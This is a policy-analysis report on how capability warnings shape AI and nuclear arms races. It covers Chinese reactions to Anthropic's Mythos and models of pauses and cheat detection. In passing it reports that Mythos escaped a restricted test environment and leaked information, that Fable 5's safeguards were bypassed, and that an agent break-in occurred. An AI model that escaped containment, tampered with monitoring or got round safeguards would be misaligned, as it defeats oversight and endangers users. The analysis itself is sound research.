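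Sputnik clearly changed American priorities, but it can't explain most of the work behind the satellite the Americans launched less than four months later. They must have developed much of the technology beforehand. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to illustrate their model, in which rivals cut back on safety in a close race, but their account is about speed and gives no evidence that the Americans took less care.

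In the same month as Sputnik, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Sputnik probably made the boast easier to believe, since it had just shown what a Soviet rocket could do. Khrushchev later acknowledged that he had been bluffing. The US Air Force had independently overestimated the Soviet arsenal, predicting hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959.

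The resulting fear of a *missile gap* contributed to a rapid American build-up. By Emery-Xu and colleagues' count, the United States had 40 of these missiles in 1961 and the Soviets had four. By 1965 the United States had produced more than 1,000, though fewer may have been ready to launch.

These figures also cast doubt on the idea that the false belief caused the whole build-up. American officials learned in 1961 that their estimates had been wrong, and the United States produced all but about 40 of those missiles after that. It may have ordered many of them earlier, and officials may have had other reasons to want them. Either way, correcting the mistake did not stop the build-up. Khrushchev's boast had helped to create a real gap, with the Soviet Union behind. According to Holloway, Soviet leaders decided after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to match American numbers because they thought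 the United States wouldn't otherwise treat them as equals.

### The German bomb that was not close

The British and American atomic projects began largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. The fear was reasonable at first. In September 1939 the German army took over fission research and had its scientists study the prospects for a bomb, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. But the book chapter *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* explains that Germany decided against a serious effort in 1942. Holloway cites an estimate that the German project probably involved about 1,000 people.

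The Americans didn't know that the German program had stalled, and they greatly expanded their own. If Holloway is right about why Stalin restarted uranium research in 1942, the German program helped to start the Soviet one too. Germany surrendered before the American bomb was ready, and Truman used it against Japan.

Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 that atomic bombs might be possible. He later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this remark as a letter to Roosevelt, but they cite a 1947 issue of *Newsweek*, published two years after Roosevelt died.

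Better information about Germany's bomb program might have slowed the Manhattan Project, but it is hard to see how Germany could have provided it convincingly. A wartime message from Berlin saying that Germany had given up on the bomb would have looked like a trick, much as the British report did to Beria.

### What the historical cases can support

Governments sped up after the best-known demonstrations: Hiroshima, the first Soviet test and Sputnik. They also sped up when they overestimated a rival, as the Americans did with Germany and then with Soviet missiles. Secrecy didn't prevent either reaction. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, and the Americans would probably have worried less about a German bomb if they had known how little the Germans were doing.

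Secrecy may have worked better for South Africa, which assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that South Africa avoided a race because its rivals didn't know how advanced its program was. But the superpowers already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and few of South Africa's other opponents could have built one.

There are only about ten episodes here, and all except South Africa's fall between 1939 and 1965 and involve the same few governments. Some also overlap, since Truman's remark, Hiroshima and the Smyth Report all came in the four weeks before a single Soviet decision.

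The selection of cases probably makes disclosure look more dangerous than it is. Historians write about Sputnik because a space race followed, and they have much less to write about when a government learns of a rival's lead and carries on as before. Outsiders learned how little use the Soviets made of the British report in 1941 and the American test in 1952 only decades later, when Soviet records and witnesses became available.

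These cases are much better evidence of how states react to news of a rival's lead than of how they would react to a warning that an AI system had escaped its developer's control. None of them involved a confidential warning about a danger that both sides shared. Truman's remark at Potsdam comes closest, because he made it privately to a rival leader, but he told Stalin about a weapon that the United States was about to use and said nothing about any danger to Americans.

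## What China did after Anthropic announced Mythos

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it described a shared danger, unlike Truman at Potsdam, because attackers anywhere could use such a model against common software. The announcement is therefore the closest real case to a capability warning about AI, although it came from a company and went to everyone at once. In the following months, a Chinese company unveiled what it called China's version of Mythos, and the Chinese government agreed to talk to Washington about AI risks. Some of this would probably have happened without the announcement.

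### What Anthropic claimed and what British testers confirmed

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, almost all without human steering. It described three examples that the software's maintainers had already fixed. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

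Chinese engineers could check these examples against the repaired code. For many flaws that still had no fix, Anthropic published a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from a full description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written it by April. A government could use this method to show later that it had evidence when it sent a warning, without revealing the evidence at the time.

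Anthropic also predicted that these abilities would soon spread, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It called the abilities another reason for the United States and its allies to "maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". A Chinese official who suspected that the warning was really about American power could quote that line.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview within weeks. AISI reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, completing an average of 22 steps across all ten. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which AISI tested in May, finished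 the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

These results confirmed that Mythos could carry out a long attack by itself, but Quinn points out in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that AISI could not determine whether it could attack well-defended systems. The results also came from the government of an American ally, so Beijing may have given them less weight than London did.

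### How Chinese commentators reacted

Most Chinese commentators seem to have believed Anthropic's claims about Mythos. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, describes the mood in the Chinese technology press as slightly grudging respect, with few people loudly doubting the claims. They believed the company even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports export controls against China and some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI". Many Chinese programmers like Claude, however. One pseudonymous writer defended the decision to withhold Mythos, arguing that Anthropic had to publicize the threat to get anyone to act, but that releasing the model might have set off a catastrophe.

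Others were alarmed. An anonymous security researcher told the outlet X.PIN that if Anthropic's technical claims were true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river. The researcher later called this hyperbole, but still worried that amateurs might soon manage attacks that used to take an expert months, and therefore thought it made sense to give large companies early access to the model.

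Some commentators were suspicious, mostly of Anthropic's motives. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, wrote that "collecting protection money makes money too". It imagined Amodei warning companies that evil nations were only six months to a year behind, then deciding whom to protect first by how much they paid and how closely their values matched his. The technology blogger Cyber Zen Heart thought Anthropic's concern about safety was genuine but also helped it justify a higher price.

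Unlike the disbelief that greeted GPT-2, this suspicion implies that the model was powerful, since a company can collect protection money only if the threat is real. A reader who accepted Founder Park's account might be more worried than one who trusted Anthropic, because the people in control of the model would be using it for their own gain.

Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC worried that Anthropic had shut China out. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for sharing Mythos with defenders, could use the model to strengthen their systems and learn from one another. Chinese companies would have to develop similar tools alone, so the gap between China and the United States would widen. The analysts also warned that Mythos had found serious flaws in software used by Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies, which would have to find and repair the flaws themselves.

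They overstated this second problem, since Chinese companies can install the fixes that Linux or FFmpeg releases. But those companies got no early notice of the flaws.

ChinaTalk also mentions that Mythos had escaped from a restricted test environment and leaked information to the open internet. A Chinese laboratory might have taken this as a reason to check whether its own models could do the same. In the passages ChinaTalk translated, the writers discuss what Mythos could do to software, who would be allowed to use it and what it would cost, but not the escape. This is a small selection, but it suggests that readers may overlook evidence of a shared danger when the same message also reveals an advantage.

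### The 360 group's answer to Mythos

On 24 June, 78 days after the announcement, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, presented two tools at a conference in Beijing. One, Tulongfeng, searches for software flaws, and Zhou called it "China's version of Mythos". The other, Yitianzhen, automates defense. The Straits Times' *China’s 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) reports that Zhou put Chinese models 20% to 30% behind American ones in basic ability. He said China couldn't wait for them to catch up, so his company had combined the models it could get with security expertise, databases of flaws and automated tools.

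Zhou warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could use models like Mythos to search Chinese systems for weaknesses while China had nothing comparable. According to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, he called Mythos a cyber-nuclear weapon and said China needed an equivalent deterrent, arguing that nuclear war had never happened because both sides had the bomb. This is the clearest example of a prominent Chinese figure treating Mythos as a reason to race. But Zhou sells security software and doesn't set government policy, though he sits on China's top political advisory body.

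The evidence for his claims is thin. According to 360, Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. Reuters could not verify either number. Many of the others may be real but not yet checked.

In April, Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich in Switzerland, examined some of 360's earlier claims in an analysis of an older system. The system had reportedly helped the company find close to 1,000 flaws and win a major Chinese hacking contest. 360 said its AI had taken minutes to find a critical flaw in Microsoft Office that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. It also claimed to have found a Windows flaw that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. Benincasa considered the system significant but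 not yet equal to Mythos as Anthropic had described it. He compared it to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the search for flaws but doesn't carry out the whole search by itself.

The older system also shows that 360 didn't start this work because of Mythos. Earlier in the year, the company had said it had AI tools for finding flaws and combining them into attacks (Insurance Journal, 2026). The Chinese government had been encouraging such work for years. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes government-backed competitions to automate finding, fixing and exploiting flaws.

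360's count of flaws more than tripled between April and June. The company may have put more effort into the work after the announcement, but the count could also have risen because it kept running its automated tool or counted flaws differently the second time. The sales pitch clearly changed after April, since Zhou now had a famous American model to compare his product with.

### GLM-5.2 and the wait for a Chinese Mythos

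Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and the model won praise in Silicon Valley for seeming to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at long autonomous tasks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

But AISI's independent tests in July put its hacking skills months behind those of the best American models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also fell short in the joint British and American test, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), and neither model matched Mythos.

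Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, estimated in June that China would have a Mythos-class model before the first quarter of 2027. That month David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. Counted from the April announcement, that lead would end between October 2026 and January 2027. Tang's estimate was therefore roughly what one would expect if Chinese laboratories kept to their usual pace.

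Ordinary competition could also explain GLM-5.2. In March, before Anthropic announced Mythos, USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress, said that open publishing was helping Chinese laboratories improve their models faster and that top American models had only a narrow lead. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 less than three months after the announcement, so it had probably done much of the work beforehand.

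There is no sign so far that the gap has started to close, as it might have if the announcement had sped up Chinese laboratories. Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag in cyber skills was no shorter than AISI's July estimate, though the two measured the lag differently. But a decision in May to build more data centers would hardly have affected any model by October. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, also told Axios that China may have better models than it has shown.

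### Washington's June suspension

Fable 5 and the stronger Mythos 5 went offline on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release. Somebody had found a way around the safeguards and got the model to reveal flaws that attackers could use, and the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend exports to all countries and all foreign nationals. On 1 July, with the Commerce Department's approval, Fable 5 returned worldwide and Mythos 5 returned only for a vetted group of American users, according to a column in The Wire (2026).

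The order took little away from China, because Anthropic didn't officially offer Claude there, but it gave Zhou a better argument. Speaking 12 days into the suspension, he described Fable 5 as a neutered civilian version of Mythos. He said Washington had blocked it because anyone who got around its safeguards might have the full power of Mythos, and the United States wanted a monopoly on that power. The suspension explains part of his speech, but it doesn't explain his company's tools, which the company can't have built in 12 days.

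The suspension probably also made Anthropic's warning more believable. A government order that stopped an American company's foreign sales for 19 days is harder to dismiss as advertising than the April announcement was. The column in The Wire says Beijing concluded from the order that it needed an equivalent. This is plausible, but the column quotes no Chinese official saying so.

The effects of the warning and the exclusion are hard to separate. If Anthropic had announced the same abilities but offered to scan the software of Chinese hospitals and banks too, the IDC analysts would have had much less to complain about. Zhou could not have said so easily that only Americans could see the weaknesses in Chinese systems, though he could still have feared an American attack. If Anthropic had kept Mythos secret, Chinese companies would have been just as excluded but would not have known it.

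### From fear of a weapon to talks on AI risk

The Chinese government first responded with talks. In May, about five weeks after the announcement and shortly before President Trump's visit to Beijing, officials said that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions about reviving talks on an emergency channel, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The word "reviving" implies that the two governments had discussed such a channel before Mythos existed.

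During the visit, the delegations discussed how to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Beijing wanted to talk because the United States was ahead. Concern about Mythos and the American lead could both explain China's interest, since Mythos was the most visible sign of that lead.

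Chinese officials were also afraid of the model. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which relays a Bloomberg report from before the September summit, says that officials privately saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon against China and resented having no access to it even for ordinary use. They were drafting countermeasures, such as sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington acted first. But they wanted the coming AI talks to have a "win-win" tone. The same fear seems to have encouraged them both to prepare for conflict and to negotiate.

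China was meanwhile deciding how open to be with its own models. President Xi Jinping spoke in favor of open-source AI at a conference in July. Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report from that month that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to technology from its top laboratories. Analysts on ChinaTalk's July podcast *Kimi and Xi* asked whether Beijing had any way to catch a Chinese model as capable as Mythos before a company released it for anyone to download.

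The talks did not soften the rhetoric about the race. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that Bessent said on 8 September there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. He also said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China would never allow any country to dominate AI.

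Twelve days after his speech, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, both governments had agreed to set up the system.

### Why Beijing agreed, according to Bessent

In an interview published on 3 October, Bessent gave his own account of China's motives: "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are" (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He estimated that some Chinese models were 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones, and said they had no guardrails and could go anywhere in the world. This is close to Zhou's estimate of a 20% to 30% gap, though neither man said what his percentages measured.

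Bessent's example of what had changed minds in Beijing was an incident in which Moonshot's Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. UDN explains that Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi of feeding their users' conversations into Claude and training their own models on its answers. Chinese officials had good reason to be upset that private data had reached an American company. But the incident is better evidence of how Moonshot handled data than of how powerful Kimi was, so it doesn't support Bessent's point very well.

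Bessent was also describing what Beijing thought, and he had an interest in presenting Chinese models as dangerous. But if his account is right, Beijing became more willing to talk partly because it learned something about its own technology. An American warning could have a similar effect if it led Chinese laboratories to test their own models.

The July break-in at Hugging Face may also have mattered. In May the reported subject was non-state groups misusing powerful models. By September the talks also covered AI agents that nobody controls, the danger the break-in had demonstrated. The governments then agreed on a channel for incidents, not for new capabilities. Brown's article doesn't mention the break-in, so the link is only a guess based on the timing and the subject, but Mythos alone would be a poor explanation for a channel limited to incidents.

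### How much the announcement can explain

Each of the main Chinese responses had begun before April, had other causes afterward, or both.

| Response | What existed before 7 April | What else may have contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 360's new tools | The company's earlier AI tools and years of state support | Exclusion from Glasswing, the June suspension and a chance to sell more software |
| GLM-5.2 | Rapid progress at Chinese laboratories | Competition for customers |
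| Talks and the incident channel | Earlier talks on an emergency channel | Two planned summits, the July break-in and the Kimi data leak |

The evidence that Mythos helped to start the talks is fairly good, because officials said so at the time and the talks followed within weeks. However, a government gives up little by agreeing to talk, and the channel had not visibly opened by late November. The evidence that Mythos sped up Chinese development is weaker, consisting mostly of Zhou's speech, the fears that Bloomberg reported and products that were probably under way already. To show that China had sped up, researchers would need to find money, chips or staff that the government or its laboratories moved because of Mythos, and a military program could hide all three.

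The announcement may have had more effect on who wins arguments inside China, where anyone who wanted money for automated hacking could now point to an American model that a foreign government had tested. The Soviet hydrogen bomb began similarly, when Truman's announcement prompted Beria to act on work that his physicists had already recommended. Researchers could trace that decision only after seeing Beria's letter, and nobody outside the Chinese government has seen the equivalent papers on Mythos.

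There is also no comparison case in which a developer built a similar model and kept quiet about it. The closest is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was a similar jump in cyber ability, but OpenAI put it on sale soon after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos. Zhou's speech and the reported fears of Chinese officials both focus on Mythos. Withholding a model may therefore frighten a rival more than selling a similar one, but Mythos also came first and was in the headlines for two weeks before GPT-5.5 came out.

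If Washington had sent Beijing a confidential message instead, Zhou could not have built a product launch around it, and Chinese investors would not have heard of it. But a message from the American government would have been easier for Chinese officials to read as a threat than a company's blog post. They would also have had someone to reply to. Anthropic doesn't operate in China and couldn't promise Beijing that no American agency would use Mythos against it, but Washington could have made that promise in the same message if it was willing to.

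## Whether a promised pause changes the incentives to warn and to hide

A government that warns a rival about a dangerous capability could also promise to stop development. If Washington told Beijing that an American model could break into hospital computer systems, and that American laboratories had stopped training stronger models, Chinese officials would have less reason to suspect Washington of trying to slow only China. But American laboratories would also have a new reason not to look for such capabilities, or not to report any they found.

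### Four promises a leader could make

A *conditional pause* is a promise to stop or slow development after a crossing, on stated conditions. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and each side makes a month of progress for every month it works. The leader could promise only to warn. It could also promise to pause for four months, either whatever the follower does or only if the follower pauses too. Or it could promise to pause until it meets a safety condition, such as a model not tampering with its monitoring software in 1,000 consecutive tests.

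The table shows the leader's remaining lead when the pause ends, assuming that it takes eight months to meet the safety condition.

| What the leader promises | Follower pauses too | Follower continues openly | Follower continues secretly |
|---|---|---|---|
| To warn | 10 months, if the follower pauses for four | 6 months | 6 months |
| To warn and pause for four months | 6 months | 2 months | 2 months |
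| To warn and pause for four months if the follower does | 6 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| To warn and pause until its model is safe | 6 months | Follower leads by 2 months | Follower leads by 2 months |

After a warning alone, a follower that pauses makes its own models safer but falls further behind. It gains nothing from secrecy because it has promised nothing.

If the leader pauses alone, the follower can catch up openly. If the leader pauses only when the follower does, the follower can't gain on it by working openly, because the leader will keep working too. Pausing then protects the follower from both countries' models without putting it further behind. But the follower can now gain on the leader only by pretending to pause and working in secret, so a conditional promise gives it a stronger reason to hide its work than an unconditional one does.

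If the leader pauses until it meets a safety condition, a follower that continues development gains more the longer the safety work takes. A leader that sees its lead disappearing will be tempted to declare its model safe early. The follower has a better reason to pause if both countries must meet the condition, because it can then shorten the pause by helping with the safety research.

The table probably makes a one-sided pause look worse than it is, because followers learn from leaders, and a leader that stops produces nothing new for them to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through *diffusion*, the spread of the leader's methods. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a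 leader that has stopped. Gan took the 12 months from an AI Futures Project scenario and used it to calculate that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, so neither number is a measurement.

In the same example, the chance of a catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. It falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for a year to do safety research, and to 27% if both do. On these numbers, the leader could get nearly all the benefit by pausing alone. But Gan assumes that the first country to finish developing top-level AI ends the danger for everyone, perhaps by using it for defense. Without that assumption, the risk after a two-year mutual pause is 79% instead of 7%.

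A safety condition that only the leader follows can even do harm. Gan considers a limit on monthly risk, which the leader meets by slowing down just enough. The limit cuts the risk from the leader's own models from 75% to 65%, but if the follower keeps racing, it raises the total risk from 80% to 97%. The leader slows down mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up then.

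Other models differ on whether it is dangerous to let a rival catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a hostile and capable follower gambles on untested technology while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A one-sided pause might make such a rival gamble less, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the same pause would lead both sides to cut back on safety.

### Which promise is most convincing

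A pause makes a leader's warning more credible, because a leader that had made up the danger would give up months of progress for nothing. This works only if the follower can see that the leader has stopped.

A one-sided pause is more convincing than one that requires the follower to pause too, because a dishonest leader would also have reason to offer the conditional pause. If the follower refuses, the leader loses nothing, and if it accepts, the leader keeps its six-month lead and faces less competition. Beijing could therefore see an American offer of a mutual pause as an attempt to freeze the race while the United States was ahead.

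The leader could get some of both advantages by pausing for one month unconditionally, then extending the pause a month at a time as long as the follower also pauses. If the follower refused, the leader would still lose the first month, but no more.

### Why a duty to pause is a reason to hide

A leader that has promised to pause after a crossing can avoid the pause by not reporting the crossing. It has reason to be honest only if

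cost of pausing < (chance of being caught × cost of being caught) + value of the rival's restraint

The leader's net loss from pausing here is whatever it gives up minus the harm from any accidents it avoids. It is therefore easier for the leader to be honest about crossing a capability threshold when the crossing mainly reveals a hazard to the developer, and harder when it reveals an advantage.

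Suppose a four-month pause would cost the leader $10 billion. If the leader hides the crossing, it has a 20% chance of being caught and losing $30 billion in trade and trust, so hiding costs $6 billion on average. Four months of restraint by the rival would be worth $5 billion to the leader.

| What the leader has promised | Cost of pausing | Cost of hiding, including lost restraint | Does honesty pay? |
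|---|---|---|---|
| To warn | $0 | $6 billion | Yes |
| To warn and pause alone for four months | $10 billion | $6 billion | No |
| To warn and pause for four months if the rival does | $10 billion | $11 billion | Yes, barely |
| To warn and pause until safe, with the rival pausing too | $20 billion | $16 billion | No |

These figures leave out the information that the warning reveals. They also assume that the rival accepts the offer in the third row. If the rival refuses, the leader doesn't have to pause, so the promise gives the leader no reason to hide. In the last row, the pause lasts eight months, which doubles the loss from pausing and the value of restraint, but the penalty for hiding stays the same. Long pauses therefore need better detection or heavier penalties than short ones.

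The leader could also avoid a pause less conspicuously than by hiding a test result, such as by delaying the test and blaming a staff shortage. Suppose the rival might notice half the time but could prove little, so being caught would cost the leader only $6 billion. The average cost would be $3 billion, and adding $5 billion for the lost restraint brings the total to $8 billion, less than the $10 billion cost of pausing. A leader in the third row would therefore report a crossing it had found but delay a test that might find one.

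The leader could also redefine the threshold. Everyone would notice, but the leader could say the old test was out of date, and sometimes that would be true, as Anthropic's difficulty in measuring Model 2 suggests. Outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from an excuse, so the penalty is likely to be small.

A company's incentives differ from its government's. A laboratory that reports a crossing to its government bears most of the losses from the pause, while the whole country benefits from the rival's restraint. If domestic competitors can keep working, the laboratory may have reason to hide the crossing even when its government would want to report it. A government that promises another state a pause would therefore have to apply it to all its laboratories or compensate the one that reports.

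### Slowing down when the rival might not

The value of a rival's restraint depends on whether the rival will actually hold back. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety work and lets its rival catch up. The danger lies between their two cutoffs, where racing and pacing are both stable.

| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader races from the start | 0.3448 |
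| The leader slows down, but the rival keeps racing after drawing level | 0.3396 |
| The leader slows down, and the rival slows down after drawing level | 0.370 |

The values are in units of the leader's starting rate of profit, and the last one follows from the paper's formulas. The leader loses 1.5% by slowing down if the rival doesn't reciprocate and gains about 7% if the rival does. If the leader's only alternative is to race throughout, it should slow down when it thinks the rival is more than 17% likely to reciprocate.

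A follower that intends to reciprocate a pause still races until it catches up, so at first it behaves like one that will never slow down. If Washington paused and Beijing kept going, American officials could reasonably disagree for months about whether the pause was working. Beijing could reduce this uncertainty by saying in advance where it would stop and letting others check when it got there.

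### How quickly each side must notice cheating

Once both sides have slowed down, either can cheat by developing faster in private. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between when a firm builds a model and when it deploys it. The rival sees the model only when the firm deploys it, and then races forever. By then the cheater has a lead that the rival can't remove.

With α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and safety work moving at half of full speed, pacing forever is worth 0.4. If the hazard is constant whenever deployed models are ahead of safety, cheating is worth

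(1 − x) ÷ (1.5 + hazard) + x ÷ (2 + hazard), where x = e^(−(1.5 + hazard) × lag)

The first part is the cheater's gain while the rival still paces, and the second is its gain after the rival starts to race. Pacing survives as long as the total is no more than 0.4. At a hazard of 0.9, the total is 0.345 if the rival notices at once and up to 0.417 if it never does. It reaches 0.4 at a detection lag of about 0.61.

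| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | If one unit of time is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | Just over 10 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6 years |
| 1.0 | Any | No limit |

Faster detection matters most when the danger is only just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Kokotajlo guesses that a capability is announced three to nine months after it first exists, which is within even the ten-month limit. But the ten-year time unit is arbitrary. With a five-year unit, the limit at a hazard of 0.6 would be about five months, which is shorter than some of the lags he describes.

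Another assumption in the model is that a firm's private AI models neither earn money nor endanger anyone before the firm deploys them. Real laboratories use unreleased AI models to speed up their own research, and such a model could escape. Both the research use and the risk of escape make secret development more important than it is in the formula.

Honest warnings would shorten the lag, since each side would hear about a crossing when testers found it, perhaps months before the model came out. But a state that is secretly breaking its promise won't report its own progress, so warnings help mainly if somebody can check that a silent state has nothing to report. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, who work inside a company and track its private research. To do the same, two governments would have to let each other's inspectors, or a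 third party's, into laboratories they consider vital to national security.

### How faster detection can first make things worse

Better monitoring doesn't always help, because it also makes it easier to wait for the other side to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at full speed until they choose to stop for good. Only advancing is dangerous, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep earning from what they have built. When one firm stops, the other finds out only after a random delay. Each firm fears that the other may be irrational and never stop. *Trust* is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

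When the average delay is two units of time, their example has three zones:

| Trust in the rival | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until a disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may both stop at once, or both race until a disaster |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms are increasingly unlikely to race forever as trust grows |

These thresholds are low because a firm earns 10 if both stop immediately but only about 1.2 if both race forever, which makes even a small chance of success attractive. If stopping left some danger behind, as it does in the other model, firms would need more trust.

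The table gives a firm's expected value from each plan when trust is about 8% and detection improves. The columns for stopping on an agreed date and for waiting assume that a rational rival stops on that date, while the column for stopping first assumes that the rival stops only after seeing this firm stop.

| Average delay | Stop on the agreed date | Wait to see the rival stop | Stop first | Race forever |
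|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When detection is slow, the firms can agree on a date to stop, because a firm that waited for proof that its rival had stopped would face a long period of danger. When the delay falls to 1, waiting becomes the better plan, so neither stops on the agreed date. Stopping first is still worth less than racing, so both race. At a delay of 0.5, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. At this level of trust, cooperation fails once the average delay falls below about 2.3 and becomes possible again below about 0.56.

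A warning with a visible pause could raise trust directly by convincing Beijing that Washington is at least willing to stop. That could matter more than modestly better inspections. An agreement to stop on the same day might fail if inspections were good enough to tempt each side to wait for proof that the other had stopped, but too slow for either to risk stopping first.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

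Even a well-monitored pause may not last. Companies can keep building data centers while their researchers are idle, so a country that cheats late in a pause starts with more computing power. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, and a follower that secretly resumes at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch the leader. A follower that resumes two years later needs less than six months.

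The leader has less time to discover and respond to cheating that starts late in the pause than to cheating that starts early. If the leader takes ten months to notice, it can restart before losing its lead if the cheating began at the start of the pause, but not if it began after the first year.

Gan gives each country a value of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, and 1 if the other catches it in time and resumes racing. If inspectors have a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, no more than keeping the promise. But as the time available shrinks, keeping the chance that high requires more expensive monitoring.

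| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

In Gan's model, racing has a payoff of 1, so the countries would pay for monitoring until month 18.9 and then abandon the pause. If they also verified that both were doing the same safety research, the pause could last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost would prevent it from starting. Gan stresses that these dates come from illustrative payoffs and aren't forecasts. The model also includes only the money spent on monitoring, but governments may worry more about what inspectors would see.

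Closer rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap on its own, which is too little time for a pause at this monitoring cost. Limits on China's chips could therefore make a pause easier to keep, though they also make Beijing less willing to trust the country offering it.

A warning that convinced both governments that racing was close to suicidal could also make them want a pause but leave them unable to enforce it, because the threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the leader would carry it out. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, the leader would at first rather stay paused and lose its lead than join a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe. The follower knows this, so even perfect monitoring wouldn't deter it from cheating. After about six months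 of safety research, a race looks survivable enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

The leader could instead reward the follower for staying behind. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) describes a deal in which the leader keeps developing AI and passes on one older discovery each time it makes a new one. In return, the follower does no research of its own on the dangerous technology. If either breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

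The gap stays the same, and the follower gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for the research. Fewer accidents happen because only one country is trying out new discoveries. The leader also benefits from this and can expect to finish first.

Whether both sides accept the deal depends on the size of the gap between them. In one example with very high stakes, a follower one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. At a gap of two, both accept. At three or more, the leader sees too little threat to share anything. A warning that corrected the follower's estimate of the gap could therefore make a deal possible or impossible. When everyday AI brings smaller benefits, there is no upper limit on the gap at which both accept, and a follower far enough behind may stay out of the race even without a deal.

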